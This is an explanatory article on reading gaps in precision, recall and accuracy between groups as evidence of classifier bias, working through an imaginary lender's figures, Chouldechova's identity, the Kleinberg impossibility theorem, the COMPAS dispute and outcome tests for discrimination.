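# Performance gaps between groups as evidence of classifier bias: how to read differences in precision, recall and accuracy

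## What do precision, recall and accuracy count, and what is a gap between groups?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories using the information available at the time. Lenders use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to decide who gets an interview, and some courts use them to estimate who will be rearrested if released. A typical system computes a score for each person, such as the estimated chance of repaying, and approves everyone whose score reaches a threshold. The score may come from a simple points system or from a machine-learning model fitted to the records of past applicants.

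Auditors check how well such a system performs for different groups of people, much as psychometricians have done with educational tests since the 1960s. The groups are usually based on protected categories, the traits that discrimination law singles out. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) lists race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth among those that United States law recognizes. An audit might report that a lender's model is 80% accurate for one group and 74% for another, and a newspaper or a regulator may then call the model biased. Judging that claim requires knowing what the percentages count.

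### The four cells

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Applicants who would repay are actual positives, and applicants the lender approves are predicted positives. A confusion matrix is a table that sorts applicants into four cells by whether they would repay and whether the lender approves them. An auditor needs one for each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
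|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positive, TP) | 660 | 390 |
| Approved, would default (false positive, FP) | 140 | 110 |
| Refused, would repay (false negative, FN) | 60 | 150 |
| Refused, would default (true negative, TN) | 140 | 350 |

The figures are imaginary, and they include whether each refused applicant would have repaid, which no real lender knows. In group A, 720 people would repay, compared with 540 in group B. The base rate, the share of a group that is truly positive, is therefore 72% in A and 54% in B.

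### What each metric counts

The common metrics are all fractions built from these counts, and they differ mainly in the denominator.

Recall, also called the true positive rate or sensitivity, is TP / (TP + FN), which here is the share of people who would repay that get the loan. It is 660 of 720 (91.7%) in group A and 390 of 540 (72.2%) in group B. The remainder is the false-negative rate, FN / (TP + FN), which is 8.3% in A and 27.8% in B. A qualified applicant cares about these figures because they give the probability that the lender turns down someone who would repay. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) likewise write in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that metrics that start from the actual outcome fit the perspective of the people being evaluated, since they compare people with the same outcome. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026),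 three lay participants judging a credit model based criteria on the false-negative rate, though the researchers had not offered it to them.

Precision, or positive predictive value, is TP / (TP + FP). In this example it is the share of approved applicants who repay, which is 660 of 800 in group A (82.5%) and 390 of 500 in group B (78.0%). Mitchell and colleagues set out the case that a decision-maker, such as the lender, has reason to group people by prediction because only the prediction is known when the decision is made. Precision does not count the applicants who were rejected but would have repaid. If the lender approved only the ten safest applicants in group B and all ten repaid, the group's precision would be 100% and its recall under 2%.

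Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the outcome, (TP + TN) divided by everyone. It is 80% in group A and 74% in group B. Accuracy counts a bad loan and a mistaken refusal equally, although they differ in seriousness and fall on different people. The six-point gap doesn't show that most of group A's 200 errors are mistaken approvals (140), while most of group B's 260 errors are mistaken refusals (150). A model can also have high accuracy without distinguishing between cases. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always predicts no traffic fatality, which is nearly always right but useless for assessing risk. In the lending case, approving everyone in group A would be 72% accurate.

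The false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan. It is 50% in group A (140 of 280) and 23.9% in group B (110 of 460). The selection rate, (TP + FP) divided by the number of applicants, is the share approved, which is 80% in A and 50% in B. An auditor can compute the selection rate without knowing who repaid.

### Gaps and parity criteria

A gap is the value of one of these metrics for one group minus its value for another, which is how *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) treats unfairness measures. The lender's gaps, computed before rounding, are as follows.

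| Metric | Group A | Group B | A minus B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 91.7% | 72.2% | 19.4 |
| Precision | 82.5% | 78.0% | 4.5 |
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 74.0% | 6.0 |
| False-positive rate | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Selection rate | 80.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |

Some audits compare groups by dividing their rates instead of subtracting them, which can make a gap look much larger or smaller. Recall and the false-negative rate contain the same information, and the difference between groups is the same size for both, but the ratios are very different. Group B's recall is 79% of group A's, which may sound tolerable, but creditworthy applicants in group B are 3.3 times as likely to be refused as those in group A.

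Researchers have given names to the demand that a particular gap be zero. The usual ones are:

- Demographic parity: equal selection rates.
- Equal opportunity: equal recall.
- Equalized odds: equal recall and equal false-positive rates.
- Predictive parity: equal precision.

Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), partly because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. They objected that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. They also pointed out that even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity when the groups' base rates differ.

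The imaginary lender fails all four criteria, but real classifiers often pass some and fail others. In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) trained a logistic regression on the German Credit Dataset, which covers 1,000 loan applicants, and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. The model predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women, so it failed demographic parity. Its precision was nearly equal (73% and 74%), so it passed predictive parity, and its false-negative rate was 14% for both sexes, so it passed equal opportunity. It failed equalized odds because it predicted good credit for 70% of the men with bad credit and 55% of the women with bad credit. A critic and a defender of the model could therefore both cite correct figures. Verma and Rubin also used their judgement to decide which differences were small enough to pass.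 They accepted a three-point difference on a version of demographic parity that holds credit history and a few other factors fixed.

### Which outcome counts as positive

The formulas work with either outcome as the positive one. A lender worried about losses may build a model that predicts default, which makes default the positive outcome. A positive prediction then leads to refusal, and a false negative is a defaulter whom the model classified as safe. If repayment is the positive outcome instead, a false negative is a good payer whom the lender turned away. The table below shows the same 2,000 decisions under both codings.

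| | Repayment positive: A | Repayment positive: B | Default positive: A | Default positive: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 91.7% | 72.2% | 50.0% | 76.1% |
| False-negative rate | 8.3% | 27.8% | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| False-positive rate | 50.0% | 23.9% | 8.3% | 27.8% |
| Precision | 82.5% | 78.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 74.0% | 80.0% | 74.0% |

The lender's decisions haven't changed, but group B now has the higher recall. The precision gap has disappeared because precision now measures the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, which is 70% in both groups. A lender can therefore fail predictive parity under one coding and satisfy it under the other, and the same is true of equal opportunity. Recoding doesn't affect whether the lender satisfies equalized odds, because that criterion covers both error rates and recoding only swaps them. It also doesn't change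 accuracy or whether the lender satisfies demographic parity.

A recall gap in an audit is easy to misread when the positive outcome is a bad one, such as default. Boddupalli (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, studied 1,344,936 loans from the lending platform LendingClub, with default as the positive outcome. The model caught 72.84% of the defaulters who earned under $50,000 and 55.98% of those who earned over $100,000, and the paper measures the 16.86-point difference as a failure of equal opportunity. High earners who would default were more likely to be classed as safe (about 44%, against 27% for low earners), so their lower recall does not show that the model treated them worse. If repayment is the positive outcome, this is a gap in false-positive rates, and it does not show how the model treats people who would repay. Hardt and colleagues defined equal opportunity for the "advantaged"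 outcome and gave not defaulting as an example, although elsewhere in the same paper their example of a target is "default on loan".

*CredWise* (2026) presents another credit model that predicts default and reports 16,342 false positives and 3,118 false negatives on loans from 2018. Because default is the positive outcome, the creditworthy people whom the model would have rejected are among the false positives. Specialists can also mix up which outcome is positive. Mitchell and colleagues code a granted loan as 1, but a 2020 draft of their catalogue illustrates equal precision with applicants who are denied loans, an error they later corrected.

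The remedy is to state which outcome counts as positive and to describe each error in words. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) takes non-default as positive and explains how to convert credit data that list the percentage of bad outcomes at each score. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that predicts which students at an Ontario college will complete their programs, so that advisers can help the rest. It states that "predicted successful" is the positive class and tells readers used to the opposite convention to swap positive and negative. A false negative is a student who would have succeeded anyway but takes up a scarce advising slot, and a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts. McConvey and colleagues consider the false positive the more insidious error.

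Which error harms a person depends on what the decision does to them. In medical screening, "positive" means ill, and detection leads to treatment, so the harm comes from missed cases. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) gives an example in which recall is 90% in one group and 60% in another, so sick people in the second group go undetected four times as often. For systems that flag people for an intervention, *Aequitas* (2018), which describes a toolkit for auditing classifiers, recommends comparing false negatives if the intervention helps people and false positives if it punishes them. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, is a punitive case. There "positive" means high risk, and a false positive is a defendant who was rated high risk but was not rearrested.

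### Three things people call bias

The news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS in 2016 and found that, among defendants with no later arrest, Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk rating. It called the tool biased largely because of this finding. Northpointe, the developer, replied that precision was about equal across races. The word "bias" is part of the trouble in such disputes. Mitchell and colleagues call it overloaded, and Barocas and colleagues try to avoid using it for demographic disparities because different fields understand it differently.

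Bias often just means a measured gap. The Aequitas toolkit, for example, compares each group's metrics with a fairness threshold and colors the results green or red, with green meaning no bias on that metric. In this sense, the gap alone is enough to call the imaginary lender biased. But popular usage, as Mitchell and colleagues describe it, refers to performance that differs *unjustifiably*, and measuring a gap can't show whether it is justified. Barocas and colleagues hold that whether a disparity amounts to discrimination depends on whether it is justified and whether it is harmful.

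Many people take an accusation of bias to mean an unequal standard. The lender would have one if it approved applicants from group A who had a 50% chance of repaying but demanded 70% from group B. An unequal standard and a measured gap can each exist without the other, and removing one may even create the other. To raise group B's recall to 91.7%, the lender would have to approve 495 of the group's 540 good payers instead of 390. With the same scores, that requires a lower threshold for group B than for group A. Hardt and colleagues propose group-specific thresholds of this kind. If the scores are equally sound for both groups, the lender would then be closing the recall gap by treating equally risky people differently.

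In statistics, an estimator (a procedure for estimating some quantity) is biased if it is wrong on average. Barocas and colleagues give the example of delivery estimates that are consistently a few hours too early. At least two estimates in an audit can be biased in this way. One is the model's score. If the model gives a set of applicants in group B a 60% chance of repaying and 70% of them repay, it underestimates their chance of repaying. The other is the auditor's estimate of the gap, which an unrepresentative sample or faulty records can push up or down. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish these statistical biases from what they call societal bias, in which accurate data describe an unjust world.

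The imaginary lender's eight counts establish only the gaps between the groups. Whether the lender held group B to a stricter standard or underrated group B's applicants depends on the scores behind the counts, and very different sets of scores could have produced the same counts.

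## Can gaps appear when every applicant is held to the same standard?

Gaps can appear under a uniform standard, as all of the imaginary lender's gaps did. Its scores are exactly right in both groups. Of the applicants who score 0.7, for instance, 70% would repay in group A and 70% in group B. The lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.6, regardless of group. The groups differ only in their risk distributions, meaning how many of their members have each chance of repaying.

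| Chance of repaying | Decision | A: applicants | A: would repay | B: applicants | B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Approve | 500 | 450 | 200 | 180 |
| 0.7 | Approve | 300 | 210 | 300 | 210 |
| 0.3 | Refuse | 200 | 60 | 500 | 150 |
| All | | 1,000 | 720 | 1,000 | 540 |

Adding the approved and refused rows gives the eight counts in the two confusion matrices. In group A, for example, the 660 true positives are the sum of 450 and 210.

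Precision is the average chance of repaying among the people the lender approves. Each of them has a chance of 0.9 or 0.7, but 500 of the 800 approved in group A have the higher chance, compared with 200 of the 500 in group B, so precision is 82.5% in group A and 78.0% in group B. Recall is 91.7% in group A and 72.2% in group B because 60 of group A's 720 good payers fall below the threshold, compared with 150 of group B's 540. Half of group A's 280 would-be defaulters get a loan, compared with 110 of group B's 460. The lender is right about 90% of the people with a 0.9 chance of repaying and 70% of everyone else. Group A has more people with a 0.9 chance, so its accuracy is higher, at 80% compared with 74%. These gaps appear even though any two people with the same chance of repaying get the same decision.

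A threshold of 0.6 makes commercial sense if a default costs the lender one and a half times what a repaid loan earns, because a loan to someone with a 0.6 chance of repaying then breaks even on average. To close the recall gap by approving more of group B, the lender would need 105 more good payers, all from the people who score 0.3. It would have to approve 350 of the 500 people in group B with that score, and 245 of those 350 would default. It would still refuse all 200 people in group A with the same score. Group B's precision would fall to 58.2% and its false-positive rate would rise to 77.2%, widening both gaps.

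### Chouldechova's identity

The metrics move together in this way because they are linked by one equation, which takes a few lines to derive. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to explain the dispute over COMPAS.

Let p be the base rate in a group of N people. The group has pN positives, and the classifier approves a share 1 − FNR of them, so the number of true positives is (1 − FNR) × pN. The group also has (1 − p)N negatives, and the number of false positives is FPR × (1 − p)N. Among approved people, a share PPV are true positives and a share 1 − PPV are false positives, so the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal gives

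FPR × (1 − p) / ((1 − FNR) × p) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and rearranging gives the identity:

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

The lender's figures satisfy it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 0.72/0.28 = 2.571 | 0.54/0.46 = 1.174 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.175/0.825 = 0.212 | 0.22/0.78 = 0.282 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.917 | 0.722 |
| Product, the FPR | 0.500 | 0.239 |

The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any confusion matrix with at least one true positive and one negative, whether the decisions came from a careful model, a prejudiced loan officer or coin flips.

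Suppose the lender achieved 80% precision and 80% recall in both groups. The second and third factors would be the same for A and B, but the first would differ, giving false-positive rates of 51.4% for A and 23.5% for B. Changing the shared precision or recall would change both rates, but group A's would remain 2.19 times as high as group B's unless the lender approved no defaulters, which would make both rates zero. Apart from that case, when base rates differ, a classifier with equal precision in both groups must have unequal false-positive rates, unequal false-negative rates or both.

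Calibration does not guarantee equal precision. The lender's scores are perfectly calibrated within each group, yet precision differs by 4.5 points between the groups because it also depends on how many people in each group have each score above the threshold. Chouldechova (2016) wrote in the first version of the paper that a calibrated score has equal precision after thresholding, and the 2017 revision corrected this.

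### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to criminal records to see who was arrested again within two years. A new arrest counts as a positive here. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted 5 and above as higher risk. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for each race, which yield the following rates.

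| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False-positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False-negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on both error rates, since white reoffenders were also rated low-risk more often than Black reoffenders. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias and based its predictive parity defense on the last row.

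Chouldechova pointed to the base rates, 51% and 39%, which neither side had emphasized. With precision roughly equal and base rates this far apart, at least one error rate had to differ between the groups.

The identity also splits ProPublica's headline ratio, a false-positive rate for Black defendants 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, into three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the difference in recall, and 0.85 from the slightly higher precision for Black defendants. This breakdown doesn't identify causes, but it shows that equal precision didn't require the particular gaps ProPublica found. A tool could also have equal precision and equal false-positive rates, but it would have flagged a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones, whereas COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders.

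A gap can hurt people even when it is mathematically unavoidable. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives every defendant rated low-risk the minimum penalty and every defendant rated high-risk the maximum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the two groups' average penalties then equals the gap in false-positive rates times the range between the minimum and maximum. On ProPublica's figures, the average penalty for people who did not reoffend would be higher for Black defendants than for white defendants by 21% of that range. Chouldechova also compared defendants with similar records. Among people facing misdemeanor charges, the least serious category, considerable gaps remained even for those with few prior offenses.

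The base rates of 51% and 39% come from ProPublica's data and are probably too high. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset left it with too large a share of reoffenders. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also changes precision, but hardly affects the false-positive and false-negative rates. The extra reoffenders increase true positives and false negatives by roughly the same proportion, so recall barely changes, but they raise the share of high-risk ratings that look correct.

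### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no classifications. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related one for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in a group with score v, a share v are positive.
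- Balance for the positive class: positives have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: negatives have the same average score in both groups.

The imaginary lender meets only the first of the three conditions. People who would repay have an average score of 0.79 in group A and 0.66 in group B. People who would default average 0.54 in group A and 0.40 in group B.

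By the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Calibration makes a group's total score equal to its number of positives. If the group has base rate p, and its positives have an average score of x and its negatives y, then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). Two groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same base rate. The exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0, so the fraction becomes 0/0 and doesn't constrain p. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: if a score nearly meets all three conditions, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal. Both versions apply to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

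Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible but do not guarantee them. Kleinberg and colleagues show this compatibility by giving everyone the base rate as a score, which meets all three conditions but does not distinguish between people. Real scores can be more spread out in one group than in another even when base rates match. In a hypothetical group C, all 1,000 applicants have a 0.72 chance of repaying, so the base rate equals group A's. The lender approves all of them, and the group has 100% recall, a 100% false-positive rate and 72% precision, compared with 91.7%, 50% and 82.5% in group A.

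Researchers disagree about what the theorem means. Kleinberg and colleagues treat all three conditions as natural notions of fairness and the conflict between them as an unavoidable trade-off. They call calibration "clearly crucial" but think it may still matter that a tool violates the other two. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, find little to regret in the result, because they think infra-marginality makes the conflicting criteria poor measures of fairness.

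### Infra-marginality

Whether a lender has one standard or two depends on how it treats people near the threshold, whom economists call marginal. Recall, precision and the false-positive rate are poor guides to the standard because they are averages that also include people far from the threshold. Economists and statisticians encountered this problem in tests for discrimination by police officers and lenders well before the debate about algorithms.

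The imaginary lender shows how sensitive the averages are to who applies. Suppose 500 more people apply from group A, each with a 0.1 chance of repaying. The lender refuses them all and changes no other decisions. Group A's false-positive rate drops from 50% to 19.2% because 450 new would-be defaulters are added to the denominator. That is below group B's 23.9%, so an auditor would report the gap in the opposite direction. Group A's recall also falls, from 91.7% to 85.7%.

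Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a similar effect in the courts. If prosecutors began to pursue minor drug offenses mainly against Black people, many new defendants with a low risk of violence would enter the system, and judges would release them before trial. The false-positive rate for Black defendants would fall, so the courts would look fairer to them by this measure even though the policy arguably harmed them.

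In a longer paper with the same title, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that enforcing equal error rates can harm the groups it is supposed to protect. Their medical example is useful because the same person would be harmed by a wrong decision and helped by a right one. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans in a national health survey have diabetes. Medical researchers have suggested screening anyone whose risk is at least 1.5%. Under that single threshold, doctors would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, the shares are 79% and 67%, which are the false-positive rates, since "positive" here means having diabetes.

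Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculate that doctors could equalize the screening rates at 75% by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. It is hard to say who would gain, because some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would miss a useful test and some white Americans at low risk would have a pointless one.

They also prove a general version, which assumes that the costs and benefits of a decision fall on the person concerned and are the same for everyone, so that one threshold is best for all. Under that assumption, for almost every set of group risk distributions, the best policy violates demographic parity and has unequal false-positive rates. "Almost every" has a technical meaning, roughly that the exceptions are coincidences that a slight change in the distributions would destroy. The theorem concerns exact equality, so it doesn't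 show whether the gaps will be large enough to matter. The assumption about costs and benefits is also demanding. It fits screening better than college admissions, where admitting one person means rejecting another, so they treat admissions separately.

A 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, would have required the tools that courts use before trial to have equal error rates across groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel had estimated the effect of equalizing false-positive rates in Broward County. They modeled each defendant's chance of a new arrest for a violent offense and supposed that judges should detain anyone above 25%. Equal false-positive rates would require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper swaps the groups when it gives these numbers, as its subsequent discussion makes clear.) Judges would then detain some white defendants while releasing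 Black defendants who posed a greater risk. They add that most violence happens between people who know each other, so the additional victims would mostly come from Black communities.

### What a uniform threshold leaves open

Critics object that the argument so far takes the risk distributions as given. Group B's lower base rate may be the result of earlier discrimination in jobs, schooling or credit itself. In the Broward court data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offense. Corbett-Davies and Goel attribute such differences to past social and economic discrimination, but reply that this history does not make an estimate of someone's present risk inaccurate. Their reply answers the charge of inaccuracy but not the complaint that group B is harmed a second time by an earlier wrong, which can apply even to a lender with perfect scores. Corbett-Davies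 and Goel allow that a society might choose different lending standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. They want it to make that choice openly, and they don't think equal error rates are a good guide to it.

The records may also be wrong. Where police patrol minority neighborhoods more heavily, arrests overstate the difference in offending, and so do base rates computed from them. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider such biased labels perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair prediction, though less so in lending, where a missed payment is the outcome the lender wants to predict.

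Even with perfect records, the shape of a group's risk distribution depends on which features the lender collects, though its average must equal the base rate. More informative features move people's estimated chances away from the average and toward 0 or 1. The lender's scores are "exactly right" only in that they correctly summarize the information it has.

Suppose the lender starts collecting rent payment records, which divide the 500 people in group B's bottom row into 200 with a 0.6 chance of repaying and 300 with a 0.1 chance. The row still contains 150 good payers, so the old score of 0.3 was correct on average, but the lender can now approve 200 more people without changing its threshold. If the lender instead ignored everything except group B's overall repayment rate, it would give everyone in the group a score of 0.54 and approve nobody.

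| Group B, threshold 0.6 | Original scores | With rent records | Group average only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50.0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| Recall | 72.2% | 94.4% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | 23.9% | 41.3% | 0% |
| Precision | 78.0% | 72.9% | undefined |
| Accuracy | 74.0% | 78.0% | 46.0% |

All three columns use perfectly calibrated scores and the same threshold. With rent records, group B's recall is higher than group A's 91.7%. The original recall gap of 19.4 points therefore depended on what information the lender had chosen to collect, and a critic can fairly ask why it had never looked at rent. But better information doesn't close every gap, and group B's precision is now almost 10 points below group A's, about twice the original difference.

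The last column shows a simple form of redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighborhoods. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants and bases its risk estimates on zip code alone. If Black applicants live mostly in areas with high default rates, and Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both races. The bank can point to this calibration while refusing people whose income and credit history would have qualified them. Refusing them loses the bank money, which is one sign of a motive other than profit. A designer who carelessly leaves out an important feature can produce the same pattern without intending to discriminate.

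A model can have a higher false-positive rate for one group even when it ranks that group's members by risk about as well as another's. In the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel's model had a much higher false-positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately degraded the Black defendants' scores by averaging high-risk and low-risk people together. The false-positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. Hardt and colleagues suggested that requiring equal error rates would encourage designers to gather better data on the worse-served group. For false-positive rates, the Broward results are evidence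 against this, because a designer could comply by making the model worse.

A single threshold sets the same standard for both groups only if the scores also mean the same thing in both. Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans of the same age and body mass index. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that if a model leaves out race, a nominal risk threshold of 1.5% works like a threshold of 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients, so Asian patients must be at higher risk to reach it.

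### Allowing for base rates

Recent work shows why it is hard for an auditor to subtract any part of a gap that unequal base rates produce by themselves and judge only the remainder.

*Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) gives conditions under which certain gaps must appear. The main condition is that as the score rises, members of one group become steadily more common relative to members of the other. The imaginary lender meets this condition, with 0.4 applicants from group A for every one from group B at a score of 0.3, 1 at 0.7 and 2.5 at 0.9. COMPAS scores for Black and white defendants meet it too. The other two conditions are that outcome rates rise with the score and that each score corresponds to the same outcome rate in both groups. When all three hold, the group with the higher base rate has a higher selection rate, recall and false-positive rate at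 any threshold that leaves some people on each side, and its precision is higher or equal. The conditions therefore determine the direction of the gaps, which Chouldechova's identity alone does not. The 500 extra applicants with a 0.1 chance of repaying could reverse the false-positive gap because adding them breaks the main condition.

Camp also derives minimum sizes for these gaps, as ratios. Either the ratio of false-negative rates is at least as large as the ratio of base rates, or the ratio of false-positive rates is at least as large as the ratio of the groups' shares of negatives, or both. For the lender, the first ratio is 3.33 against a minimum of 1.33 and the second is 2.09 against a minimum of 1.64, so both conditions hold. Camp warns against using these minimums as an allowance and flagging only the gaps that exceed them, and also against treating the results as an excuse not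 to check a model for harm. The lender shows one reason not to use them as an allowance, since its gaps are well above the minimums even though it holds every applicant to the same standard.

In *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023) would excuse some gaps that accompany a difference in risk, but not all. Suppose everyone in one group of defendants has a 51% chance of reoffending and everyone in another has a 49% chance. With a threshold of 50%, the false-positive rates are 100% and 0%. The scores are exactly right and the same threshold applies to everyone, but a two-point difference in risk seems a weak justification for treating the groups so differently. If the chances were 99% and 1%, the same gap would be easier to defend.

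Menghani and colleagues therefore permit a gap in false-positive rates up to a multiple, λ, of the difference in average risk between the groups, with the averages taken over people with a negative outcome. They limit recall gaps similarly, but average over people with a positive outcome. If λ is zero, error rates must be equal, and if λ is very large, almost any gap that accompanies a difference in risk is allowed. The lender's recall gap is 19.4 points, and the groups' average chance of repaying differs by 13.6 points among people who would repay, so the gap passes if λ is at least 1.43. The false-positive gap passes if λ is at least 1.99, so the lender passes both tests at λ = 2 but neither at λ = 1.

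λ is meant to reflect how harmful the two kinds of error are relative to an imbalance between groups. Somebody has to judge how harmful an imbalance is, because this can't be determined from the data. Unlike a bare comparison of error rates, the method makes that judgement visible.

Asking people can inform such a judgement. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 participants about a cancer-prediction system for two races. Except where figures were left out, each question reported how accurate a model was when trained on each race alone and how much training data existed for each race. Participants rated the fairness of three combined models, two with equal accuracy for both races and one that kept the accuracy difference between the separate models. They preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or the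 question gave no figures. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to rate the model that kept the difference as fairer.

The study's evidence on causes is less clear. According to the abstract, participants accepted differences especially when these fit an imbalance in the training data, but according to the introduction, they found differences less acceptable when they blamed biased or imbalanced data collection. The participants were recruited from places such as an engineering department's mailing lists and data-science groups. They never saw a base rate because Tong and colleagues expected base rates to confuse people and used accuracy instead.

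## What does a gap in each metric point to, and how can its cause be found?

Most gaps have several possible causes, and an auditor can often rule some out by checking a second statistic. For example, a difference in precision is easier to interpret if the auditor also knows what share of each group the lender approved.

### Precision and the outcome test

If one group's approved applicants repay more often than another's, the lender may be holding that group to a higher standard. This is the idea behind the outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker introduced in 1957. Becker (1993), in *Nobel Lecture*, applied it to mortgages. Researchers had compared approval rates for Black and white applicants with similar incomes and credit records, but Becker thought they should have compared loan profits instead. A bank that discriminates accepts white applicants who are barely profitable and rejects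 Black applicants who would be at least as profitable, so its loans to Black borrowers should earn more. If every loan has the same terms, comparing profits is the same as comparing precision.

Suppose groups A and B had the same risk distribution, but the lender required a 0.8 chance of repayment from B and only 0.6 from A. It would approve the 500 people in B with a 0.9 chance, and 450 of them would repay. Precision would be 90% in B and 82.5% in A, while recall would be 62.5% in B and 91.7% in A. An auditor using the outcome test would correctly conclude that B faced a stricter threshold.

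The test works here because the two groups are otherwise identical. Becker's argument is about marginal applicants, but average profit depends on every borrower, so infra-marginality can distort the comparison. If the lender applies a bar of 0.6 to all of its original applicants, precision is 4.5 points higher in group A, and the test would wrongly suggest that the lender had held group A to a higher bar.

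The test can also miss an unequal standard. Suppose group B consisted of 600 people with a 0.825 chance of repaying and 400 with a 0.7 chance, and the lender again required at least 0.8 from this group. It would approve only the 600. Precision would be 82.5%, the same as in group A, even though the lender refused 400 people in B who were as likely to repay as 300 people it approved in A.

| | A, bar 0.6 | Original B, bar 0.6 | B with A's risk distribution, bar 0.8 | B with 600 at 0.825 and 400 at 0.7, bar 0.8 |
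|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 82.5% | 78.0% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| Selection rate | 80.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Recall | 91.7% | 72.2% | 62.5% | 63.9% |
| Repayment rate of the lowest-scoring people approved | 70.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% | 82.5% |

The bottom row is a better guide than precision to how strict the bar is. Its value is the same for A and the original B, who face the same bar, and higher in both cases where B faces a stricter one.

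### Combining precision with the selection rate

An auditor who has only group totals can't compute the bottom row, but can still improve on the outcome test. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) propose concluding that a group faces a stricter bar only if the lender both approves a smaller share of the group and gets repaid more often by the people it approves. The version of group B with A's risk distribution meets both conditions. The original group B has a lower selection rate but also lower precision, so the result is inconclusive, which is appropriate because the lender uses the same bar for both groups. The result is also inconclusive when precision is equal, so this test too misses the unequal standard in the last column.

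Gaebler and Goel prove that a conclusive result is correct if the risk distributions meet Camp's main condition, that one group becomes steadily more common relative to the other as the chance of repaying rises. Under this condition, if both groups faced the same bar, the safer group's approval rate (selection rate) and repayment rate (precision) would both be at least as high as the other group's. A group with a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate must therefore have faced a stricter bar, whether or not it is the safer group.

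The condition can fail when a lender can judge risk much better in one group than in another. Group A has a lower selection rate (80% against 100%) and higher precision (82.5% against 72%) than the hypothetical group C, in which everyone has a 0.72 chance of repaying, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that A faced a stricter bar. Gaebler and Goel (2024) describe a similar case in the preprint of the paper. A lender applies a 50% bar to everyone but approves 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay.

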